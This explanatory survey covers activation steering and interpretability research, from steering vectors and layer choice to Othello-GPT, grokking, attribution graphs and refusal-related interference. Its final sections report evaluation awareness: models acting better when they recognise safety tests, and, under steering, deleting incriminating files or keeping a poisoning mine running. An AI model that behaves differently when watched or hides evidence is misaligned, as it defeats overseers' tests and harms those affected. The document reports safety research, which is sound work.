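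Earlier researchers had found steering vectors by gradient descent, running a new search for each one. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that one subtraction could be enough. They ran GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on the word "Love" and again on "Hate", and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer. They then multiplied the difference by a number that set its strength and added the result to the activations near the start of a new prompt. They called this method activation addition.

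Adding the vector changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. Turner and colleagues picked the most compelling of three completions for such examples, so the examples show what the method can do, not what it usually does. In a more systematic test with a vector for weddings, more than 90% of completions contained words about weddings at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering. The same vector barely affected the model's answers to general knowledge questions. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that the method is less convenient than a prompt because the user has to supply a layer and a strength. It also requires access to activations, which companies that offer models over the internet generally didn't give.

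A single pair leaves many unintended differences in the vector. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They added the average difference at run time, at every position after the user's prompt. When a user proposed eating only dessert, Llama 2 7B's reply called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added at strength 2, and advised against it with the vector subtracted.

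### Which layer?

Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by testing every layer at strengths of −1 and +1. In the 7B model, layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effect on all seven behaviours. Researchers still use this method. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers image-reading models to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, selected layer 21 in the same way before tuning the strength.

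The best layers to edit are usually near the middle because the network needs some layers to form a concept and more to use it. *MicroLens* (2026) shows that an edit can come too early or too late. The prompt asks for the opposite of "undue", and the model answers "due". Swapping "undue" for "rural" inside the model changes the answer to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the Jacobian lens still decodes both words as formatting symbols, so the swap doesn't exchange their meanings. From layer 21, editing the word's original position is too late because information from the word has already reached later positions. No layer works for the pair "comfortable" and "unfold", since "comfortable" becomes readable only at layer 23. A developer who edits every position doesn't face exactly this limit, but Panickssery and colleagues also saw the effect drop steeply around layer 17.

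Steering at a poor layer can be worse than not steering, according to *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026). Trying every layer is slow, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by how well they separate activations with the behaviour from those without it, and tests only the top few. Nguyen and colleagues argue that separation is the wrong criterion. They score each layer by how widely the difference vectors of individual pairs scatter before averaging. They report that steering is more effective than with separation, and that selecting the layer requires no test runs.

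Comparing layers at one fixed strength has a flaw, which Panickssery and colleagues noted. The residual stream generally grows longer from layer to layer, so a strength of 1 is a bigger push early in the network than late. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses the strength as a fraction of the activation's own length:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

The activation (2, 1, 0) has length √5, or about 2.24, so α = 0.5 adds about 1.12v. Scaling by the activation's length gives the same α a comparable meaning at every layer and in every model.

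### Every token, or only one?

For several years, researchers usually steered every token the model generated. Panickssery and colleagues already suspected that this limited how strongly they could steer before the text got worse, and suggested steering fewer positions. *One Token Can Be Enough* tested this idea on four models and five tasks, starting at the last token of the prompt and stopping after one or five tokens. Steering so few tokens often kept much of the control and preserved more of the model's general ability than steering every token.

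In one example, the researchers steered only the last token of a request for instructions to make a dangerous drug. The model wrote "Sorry" and kept refusing without further steering. It may have kept refusing because the word "Sorry" was now in its context, or because the edited activation put it into a lasting internal state. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The effect can last a long time, since steering at the start also changed how models formatted a final answer after a stretch of reasoning.

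Fewer positions can partly be offset by more strength. *One Token Can Be Enough* derives the exchange rate for a single attention head that reads from several steered positions:

strength at one position = strength at each position × (attention to all steered positions ÷ attention to that one)

If the head attends equally to four tokens, steering one of them with a strength of 0.4 has about the same effect as steering all four with a strength of 0.1. The effects are not identical because steering also changes how much attention each token receives. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) instead steers each position with probability p, so a developer can trade control for fluency by changing p.

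### Too little and too much strength

If the steering strength is too low, the output looks like the unsteered model's. For example, the probability of "bonjour" may rise tenfold, but only from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, so the word will almost never appear. If the strength is too high, the model repeats a few words or punctuation marks and stops answering the question.

The toy example shows why. The part of h that has nothing to do with French is (0.8, −0.6, 0), which has length 1, and adding v never changes it. But its length is 45% of the whole vector's at first, 20% after adding 3v, and 3% after adding 30v. Transformers rescale activations before using them, so content unrelated to French, including the user's question, shrinks towards zero as more of v is added. Some methods instead rotate h towards v, which keeps its length constant, but a large rotation still shrinks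 the other content. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares several of these methods at angles from 0° to 180°.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed what happens between these extremes in a simplified language model where each concept is a separate set of words, and compared their predictions with eleven real models. As the strength increases, the overall probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, but the probability of most individual words rises, peaks and then falls as a few words come to dominate. Words from other concepts peak earlier than words from the target concept. A useful range therefore exists in which the model favours the concept but still has many words to choose from.

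They also derived how steering affects the model's prediction error. For small strengths α, the increase in error is proportional to α², so doubling the strength quadruples it. At very high strengths the error levels off, because the output no longer depends on the prompt. With a vector for joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", whatever the text was about.

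The simplified model assumes that each text contains only one concept, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues call unrealistic, but the real models behaved much as it predicted. In all of them, the error rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction. The S-shaped curve appeared in most cases, with exceptions where punctuation became the most likely output. Steering made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, but it does not harm performance on every task, since some capping settings in *The Assistant Axis* slightly improved benchmark scores.

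### Running a sweep

This theory doesn't give the right strength for a particular model and vector, so developers still find it with a sweep, running the same test prompts at a series of strengths and measuring the target behaviour and general ability at each one. The series should include a strength of zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) has the model always pick the most probable next token, so that any difference between two outputs comes from the strength. Its run at zero then shows whether the test setup alone has changed the model's responses.

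Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose choosing the steering strength in two steps. The developer first finds the largest strength that doesn't make the output collapse, then searches below it for the strength that has the most effect without exceeding a fixed loss of quality. The developer has to judge how much loss is acceptable. *One Token Can Be Enough* tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and chose the one that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. That threshold suits a comparison of methods, but few companies would accept losing a fifth of a product's score to change its tone.

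*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the measurements into one number. A language model gives each response three grades from 0 to 4, for how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the user's instruction and how fluent it is. The combined score is the harmonic mean of these grades, which a single low grade reduces more than it reduces an ordinary average. Grades of 4, 4 and 1, for example, have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2. Increasing the steering strength tended to raise the concept grade and, past a certain point, lower the other two, so the combined score peaked at moderate strengths.

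*The Assistant Axis* tested combinations of threshold and layer range, measuring harmful responses to 1,100 jailbreaks and performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In Qwen 3 32B, the best setting capped activations in layers 46 to 53 of 64 and reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall benchmark performance.

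The choice of test can hide the damage steering does to a model's abilities. Panickssery and colleagues reported that their vectors had little effect on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. But they had reduced its questions to two options, so guessing would score 0.50. The unsteered Llama 2 13B scored only 0.63, and subtracting the hallucination vector lowered that to 0.57, a loss of almost half the model's lead over guessing.

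## Which experiments show that an explained concept drives the output?

A steering vector can change a model's output without revealing how the model normally produces it. If a developer adds a strong enough French vector, the model will write French, but a different mechanism may normally determine its language. To show that a concept drives the output, researchers have to propose an explanation of the normal behaviour and then test it.

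When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a researcher might propose that it first works out "Texas" and then recalls Austin. The researcher should commit to this explanation before intervening, because people can explain almost any result afterwards. The experiment also needs to rule out the obvious alternative, that the model has memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. If the model does use "Texas" as a step, replacing it with "California" inside the model should produce Sacramento, not just any answer other than Austin. A control intervention, such as an equally large change in a random direction, should not produce Sacramento.

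Few experiments meet all four conditions. Some of the most complete ones come from networks far too small to hold a conversation.

### An Othello board inside a network

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board, which change during play.

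In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It had 8 layers and 512 numbers per activation, versus 32 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, such as E3, not the board or the rules. On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

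Li and colleagues proposed that the network keeps track of the board. To test the main alternative, that it had memorised sequences of moves, they trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. On games it could not have seen, this copy predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares. A probe with an extra layer was wrong on only 1.7% at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% on a network with random weights, so the trained network contained information about the board that the random one lacked.

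To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe reported a board on which one square had changed, for example from white to black. If the network uses its internal board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. The researchers tried 2,000 such edits and counted as errors both the illegal moves that the network predicted and the legal moves that it missed. Half of the edits produced ordinary positions. For these, the average number of errors, judged against the edited board, fell from 2.68 before the edit to 0.12 after it. The other half produced positions that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These positions are the harder test, because the network can't have memorised a sequence of moves that leads to them.

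The control was weaker than the rest of the experiment, because Li and colleagues compared their edits with no edit rather than with random edits of the same size. But random edits would be very unlikely to produce the correct list of legal moves in nearly every case. Li and colleagues also had to repeat each edit over several layers, because later layers partly restored the original disc from information about earlier moves.

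A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A linear probe can detect this, but the earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect whether discs were black or white. With this better explanation, researchers could change a disc's owner by adding a vector, which is simpler than searching for a suitable edit. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found highly similar board features in all of them, so the internal board is not a quirk of one small network.

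Othello suits this kind of experiment unusually well because its rules determine which moves are legal after every edit. No comparable rules determine what a chatbot should say after an edit makes it less sycophantic.

### Addition on a circle

In Othello-GPT, researchers explained one representation. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains nearly the whole calculation of an even smaller network, with one layer and 512 neurons. The network adds numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 − 113 = 13.

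The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right and most of the others wrong, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues examined the finished network and concluded that it adds by rotation. If the 113 numbers are spaced evenly around a circle, 55 lies at 175.2° and 71 at 226.2°. The two angles add up to 401.4°, which is a full turn plus 41.4°, the position of 13.

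The network does this with sines and cosines. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score of about

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

where each αₖ is a weight. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. A single circle with k = 1 would barely distinguish neighbouring answers, since 13 would score 1 and 14 would score 0.998. The larger values of k, which the researchers call frequencies, wind the numbers around the circle many times, so that neighbours end up far apart. If all five weights were 1, the answer 13 would score 5 and the answer 14 about −2.

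If this explanation is right, the network should need only these five frequencies. Removing any one of them from its output scores made its error much larger. Removing all the other frequencies reduced the error by 70%, presumably because they contained remnants of the memorised answers. This second test is a strong control because it removed far more of the output than the first without doing harm. Nanda and colleagues also found ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the error, while removing only those ten made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

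Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to track how the network learned. They measured how much of its performance depended on the five frequencies and found that the rotation method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as the network shed its memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated such measurements most completely. The survey also covers a later theory in which memorising and general solutions compete. Experiments confirmed two further effects that the theory predicted. In one, a network that has already learned the general method goes back to memorising after more training on too little data.

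Even such a thorough explanation does not cover every network that learns the task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes later research in which some transformers solved modular addition with an algorithm nicknamed "Pizza" instead of the "Clock" method. Nanda and colleagues also needed a lot of manual work to explain one layer, and they could not predict when accuracy would jump.

### A state capital and a planned rhyme

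Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced parts of the calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though nobody has explained the whole calculation of a commercial chatbot. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs that uses 30 million features. Like the features of a sparse autoencoder, these are mostly inactive and easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features activated which others on the way to the answer. The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They tested it by changing the same features in the original model.

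In the graph for one prompt, the Dallas question, "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activated "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they measured the effect of any intervention. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model name things that aren't capitals. Each intervention therefore affected one step and served as a control for the other.

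Researchers replaced the model's features for Texas with features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, although the graph also showed such a link. The model used both routes at once, so the two-step explanation, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, is correct but incomplete.

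The researchers expected a different result from the rhyme experiment, which makes it more convincing. They gave the model a first line ending in "grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had assumed the model would improvise and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

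When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They also added features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. The model also wrote the rest of the line to fit the word. For example, after a first line about the silver moon's gentle light, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." As a control, they used the same features at the same strength at other positions, which had no effect. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their features may not include the planned word.

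Another test used a feature that responds when the model has to add a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. The feature was unexpectedly active in a citation of volume 36 of a scientific journal, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone who thought the feature represented citations would not have predicted that the last digit would become 8.

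When asked how it added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. But the graph showed one path that estimated a sum near 92 while another computed the last digit, 5.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The intervention method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that certain effects inside the model will match the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's answers. Some interventions also required unnaturally high activations. To make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their usual activation, a level the model may never reach on its own.

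The researchers also chose the examples from their successes. The method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only a small part of what the model was doing. They call the examples existence proofs. The experiments show that a large model sometimes reasons in two steps or plans a rhyme, but not how often.

### Replacing a country inside the model

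*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested hidden steps with the Jacobian lens, which gives researchers a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. In one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

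Astral Codex Ten illustrates the method with a question about the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. "France" appears in the lens although the question doesn't mention it. If a researcher replaces it with "China", the model gives an answer that fits China. In the paper's systematic test, the researchers used 50 questions with a hidden step like this and picked each replacement at random from the same category. The swap produced the expected answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

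The direction for "spider" might contain a little of the answer "8", and the direction for "ant" a little of "6". In that case, the swap would only have exchanged the answers and would not be evidence of an intermediate step. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself at different depths in the network. If both swaps worked by changing the answer, they should have taken effect at the same depth. The concept swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

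In a related experiment, the prompts explicitly named France and asked for its capital, language, continent or currency. The researchers made the same swap to "China" each time. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. A vector that only pushed the model towards one word could not have produced four different correct answers. The swap seems to have replaced the country, while the rest of the network still answered the question in the prompt.

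Such clean results were less common in the full experiment, which also covered months, animals and number words. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words, either because the model handles small numbers differently or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

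The researchers also tested whether the lens had found the part of the activation that drives the output. Without using the lens, they averaged activations to get a direction for each hidden concept, then split each direction into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. When they held the lens part fixed while swapping the remainder, the figure dropped to 6%.

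In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read the question. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted. The pattern held across eight passages. So the direction controls what the model reports and infers about the language, but not which language it writes when it continues a text. A developer who tested the swap only by asking the model to name the language would wrongly conclude that it also makes the model write in French.

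### Why a chatbot picks the wrong answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku can get a simple multiple-choice question wrong when the user first announces a plan to do something harmful with the answer, even if it otherwise answers correctly. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) paired each of 129 two-option questions with a statement of this kind. The model answered all 129 correctly without the statements but only 62 (48.1%) with them.

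That is close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that always recognised the right answer and deliberately gave the other one would score 0%, so this result is already better evidence of interference than of a consistent strategy of lying.

To see where the interference might come from, it helps to know how an attention head decides what to copy. The current position produces a vector called a query, and each earlier position produces one called a key. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed a method that breaks this match into contributions from pairs of features:

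attention score ≈ sum over all pairs of (query feature × key feature × strength of their interaction)

Normally, a query feature for needing a multiple-choice answer interacts positively with a key feature that marks the correct answer. Certain heads therefore attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward. Goel and colleagues considered three explanations of why this goes wrong:

- **The model treats the wrong option as correct.** If so, the "correct answer" feature should move to the wrong option. It became weaker overall, but in about 93% of cases it was still more active on the right one.
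- **The heads select the right option, and a later step reverses the choice.** If so, the heads should still attend mostly to the right option. They often attended more to the wrong one, so the problem begins earlier.
- **A feature related to refusal disturbs the heads.** Goel and colleagues found one that fits, which they call "refuse and redirect". In a broad collection of other texts, it is active when the model notices harm in a request and offers an alternative.

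This feature had a strongly negative interaction with features that detect harm, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. An option that looks harmful therefore receives less attention, and the correct answer is often the harmful one because it would help the user. The obvious guess, that this feature suppresses attention to anything marked as correct, does not fit the results, since it had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature.

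This could reverse an answer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the right option normally gets an attention score of 4 and the wrong one gets 2. The harmful statement activates "refuse and redirect", which subtracts 3 from the right option's score and 0.5 from the wrong one's. The scores are now 1 and 1.5, so the head copies the wrong letter, although the model still marks the right option as correct.

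In this example, turning off "refuse and redirect" would bring back the scores of 4 and 2. When Goel and colleagues steered negatively on that single feature, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93%, and the heads' attention moved back towards the right options. They got the same result when they changed only the queries of some attention heads in the middle layers, which is good evidence that the effect passes through those heads rather than some other route, such as making the whole model less cautious.

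A second prediction is that making the wrong option look more harmful should also help. In the example, subtracting 2 instead of 0.5 from the wrong option's score lowers it to 0, so the right option wins with a score of 1. When Goel and colleagues increased a harm-detection feature on the wrong options, accuracy rose to 81%.

A third prediction was that making the right option look less harmful would also restore the answer, but reducing the same feature there did not do so consistently. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may detect harm through many features and layers, so reducing one feature leaves the others in place. They also found that the part of the activation their features don't capture interacts with "refuse and redirect" in ways they haven't explained.

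Of the large-model experiments here, this one has the most clearly stated rival explanations. Its weakest point is the control. The 1,000 random pairs show that the interaction is unusual, but Goel and colleagues do not report steering an unrelated feature by the same amount. Random damage is still an unlikely explanation, because it would tend to push accuracy on a two-option task towards 50%, not 93%. Anthropic published the study in a collection of informal updates, which it asks readers to treat like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

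The study also doesn't explain where the behaviour came from. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly despite the harmful statements. The later training may have created the mechanism or extended an existing one. Goel and colleagues found similar interactions when a user lists medical symptoms and the model recommends a doctor instead of giving a diagnosis, and when a user asks for a fake invoice and gets a template for a genuine one.

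## Which interventions have changed behaviour that developers care about?

Developers want to correct problems such as biased decisions, misleading safety tests and harmful replies to distressed users, and researchers have reported some success with each. The best-known demonstration of steering, however, made a chatbot preoccupied with the Golden Gate Bridge rather than fixing a problem of this kind. Other interventions are useful mainly as evidence about how a model works, such as one that made a model name Sacramento as the capital of the state containing Dallas.

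### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic's researchers described a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. They turned the feature up and let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

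Anthropic called this a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That description fits the edit, which changed one feature out of millions, but the effect on behaviour was much less precise. Most replies mentioned the bridge whether or not it was relevant. Willison, in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, reports asking for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables".

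The demonstration easily passes the first test of precision, because the target behaviour changed, but it fails the second, because other behaviour changed too. Anthropic could set the strength, and anyone who knew what the feature meant could have guessed that the model would talk about the bridge, but few people would have guessed that the model would also say it looked like a bridge.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

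A more practical early result concerns a classifier that reads a short biography and predicts whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In its training data, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so it can get every training example right by using profession, gender or a mixture of both. Nothing in the data indicates which of these the developer wants it to use.

The difference shows on a balanced set, such as one with 100 biographies each of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that uses only gender gets 200 of the 400 right. One that uses only profession gets all 400 right, and its answers agree with the gender-based ones only half the time.

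*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to list the features that contributed to the classifier's decision. The researchers then looked at the texts that activated each feature and deleted the features they judged irrelevant to the job. They deleted one that detected female-related words in biographies of women, and kept one that responded to words such as "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). Their judgments supplied information that was missing from the training data, so they didn't have to collect biographies of male nurses.

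*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the task with three language models and compared this method, called SHIFT, with a newer one, CircuitLasso. CircuitLasso identified professions about as accurately as SHIFT, sometimes slightly more so, and its answers matched gender close to the ideal 50% of the time. It also needed fewer features and much less computing time, especially in large models.

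This intervention is more selective than Golden Gate Claude, because it reduces the influence of gender while the classifier still recognises professions. The researchers also predicted the effect of each deletion before testing it. They didn't need to adjust the intervention's strength, since the aim was to remove the bias entirely. But they knew in advance which cue was irrelevant, and they had a balanced dataset to check the result. A bank that suspects its loan model uses an unknown proxy for ethnicity has neither advantage. A feature can also mix information about gender and profession, so deleting it removes useful information and keeping it preserves some of the bias.

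### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Safety testers often put a model in an invented situation to see whether it misbehaves. If the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, was a serious problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

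Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for the model, describes an attempt to measure the effect by steering. The main test consisted of 100 honeypots, scenarios that give a model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting incriminating files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but in over 80% of its responses it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of cases.

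Anthropic's researchers collected 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were features of a sparse autoencoder, including four that had become more active on such tests during training, one of which was labelled "fake or suspicious content". The other directions came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the activation for "The following is a real scenario" from the activation for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered against each direction at every token. They adjusted the strength by trial and error to get the largest visible effect without making the text much less coherent, and excluded responses that were still garbled.

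All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, usually in 1% to 5% of cases and at most in 8% or 9%. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random features with the same strength. This reduced mentions of tests less and never caused misbehaviour, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect.

In one honeypot, the model works for a company and has been passing its confidential techniques to students. It can delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Without steering, the model emphatically refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When steered against a direction for being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted them. This suggests that evaluation awareness can influence a model that never mentions it. But the steered model also didn't reason about the deletion, which Anthropic says is unusual when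 the model misbehaves without steering. The steering may therefore have impaired its reasoning as well as its awareness of being tested.

The effect varied a lot between tests:

| Test | Unsteered responses that mentioned a test | Misbehaviour without steering | Highest misbehaviour with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
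| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of the research sabotage scenarios without any steering, so the newer model still did much better there. The comparison is less clear on the honeypots. The newer model misbehaved in 8 cases out of 100, which is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%, a range that includes the older model's 11%. That result was also the highest of 14, so it is likely to be high partly by chance.

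In longer audits, where another AI model invents a scenario and develops it over many turns, steering against "fake or suspicious content" had one of the strongest effects. In one scenario, the model managed a mine and learned that its runoff was poisoning nearby villages. Without steering, it called the situation a test and refused to take part, but with steering it kept production at the maximum. Where steering increased misbehaviour in these audits, the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing harmful goals unprompted.

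These experiments show what happens when researchers push on a direction, but the model might not normally rely on that direction. To check, Anthropic sampled an earlier version of the model ten times on each honeypot, without steering. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features that had grown during training weakly predicted misbehaviour. So these features probably explain a small part of the model's normal good behaviour on honeypots.

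A direction might also combine evaluation awareness with ethics, in which case steering against it would remove some of both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. The result also doesn't imply that the model was deliberately deceiving its testers, since recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles.

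This intervention has a mixed record on the four tests of precision. It reliably reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, but its effect on behaviour depended on the direction and the scenario in ways the researchers couldn't predict. The usable range of strengths was narrow, and the longer audits needed a lower strength than the honeypots. The researchers checked for garbled text, but this check would not detect subtler harm to the model's reasoning.

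### Why Neel Nanda's team takes it as a model case

Two months later, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post explaining this decision, uses the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its motivating example. In the team's view, the usual method of testing an advanced model had stopped working and interpretability researchers had fixed it.

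The team thinks the case shows how to choose a problem. Evaluation awareness was a real obstacle in a model about to be released, and the researchers could measure whether they had reduced it. The usual alternative is to write tests so realistic that the model can't recognise them, which gets harder as models improve. Researchers who already knew how to work with activations could therefore help in a way that others couldn't.

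*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also argues from this case that simple methods and partial understanding can be enough. Nobody had a full account of how the model recognised tests. The post reports that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, despite the years of work researchers had put into sparse autoencoders. Nanda (2025) draws the same lesson in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given just after the post appeared.

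The system card supports this less strongly than the post implies. Anthropic names two directions that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour in the longer audits, and there may have been others. One came from a pair of prompts, but the other was the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which the researchers found with a sparse autoencoder. The post also says that steering revealed a misbehaviour rate of roughly 8%, as if this were the model's true rate. It was the highest rate the researchers got by steering, on one of three tests. The true rate in situations the model believes to be real could be lower, if steering impaired its judgement, or higher, if the model was still partly aware that it was being tested. The post says that a core difficulty is verifying that a change comes from reduced awareness and not from side effects.

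### What a small effect leaves open

Anthropic repeated the experiment for the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, and also estimated how often the model recognised a test without saying so. The researchers used a verbalizer, a model that describes activations in words, on each turn of their automated audits. It found no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%, most of it unspoken. These appear to be the figures behind the range of 8% to 17% that Astral Codex Ten attributed to a probe. The verbalizer found awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's everyday use of the model for coding.

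The researchers then steered an early version of the model against directions for noticing a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As controls, they used directions from pairs of harmless sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Steering against the awareness directions made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Its willingness to help with harmful requests increased most. Steering had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation, and a grader never rated a response higher than 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

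This could mean that the model behaves well whether or not it recognises a test, or that the steering left most of its awareness in place. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Then

extra misbehaviour = share of cases where steering removes the awareness × rate of misbehaviour without awareness

An increase of 4 percentage points could mean that steering removed the awareness in every case and the model misbehaves 4% of the time without it. It could also mean that steering removed the awareness in only a tenth of cases and the model misbehaves 40% of the time without it. The experiment gives the same result for both models, though only the first is fairly safe.

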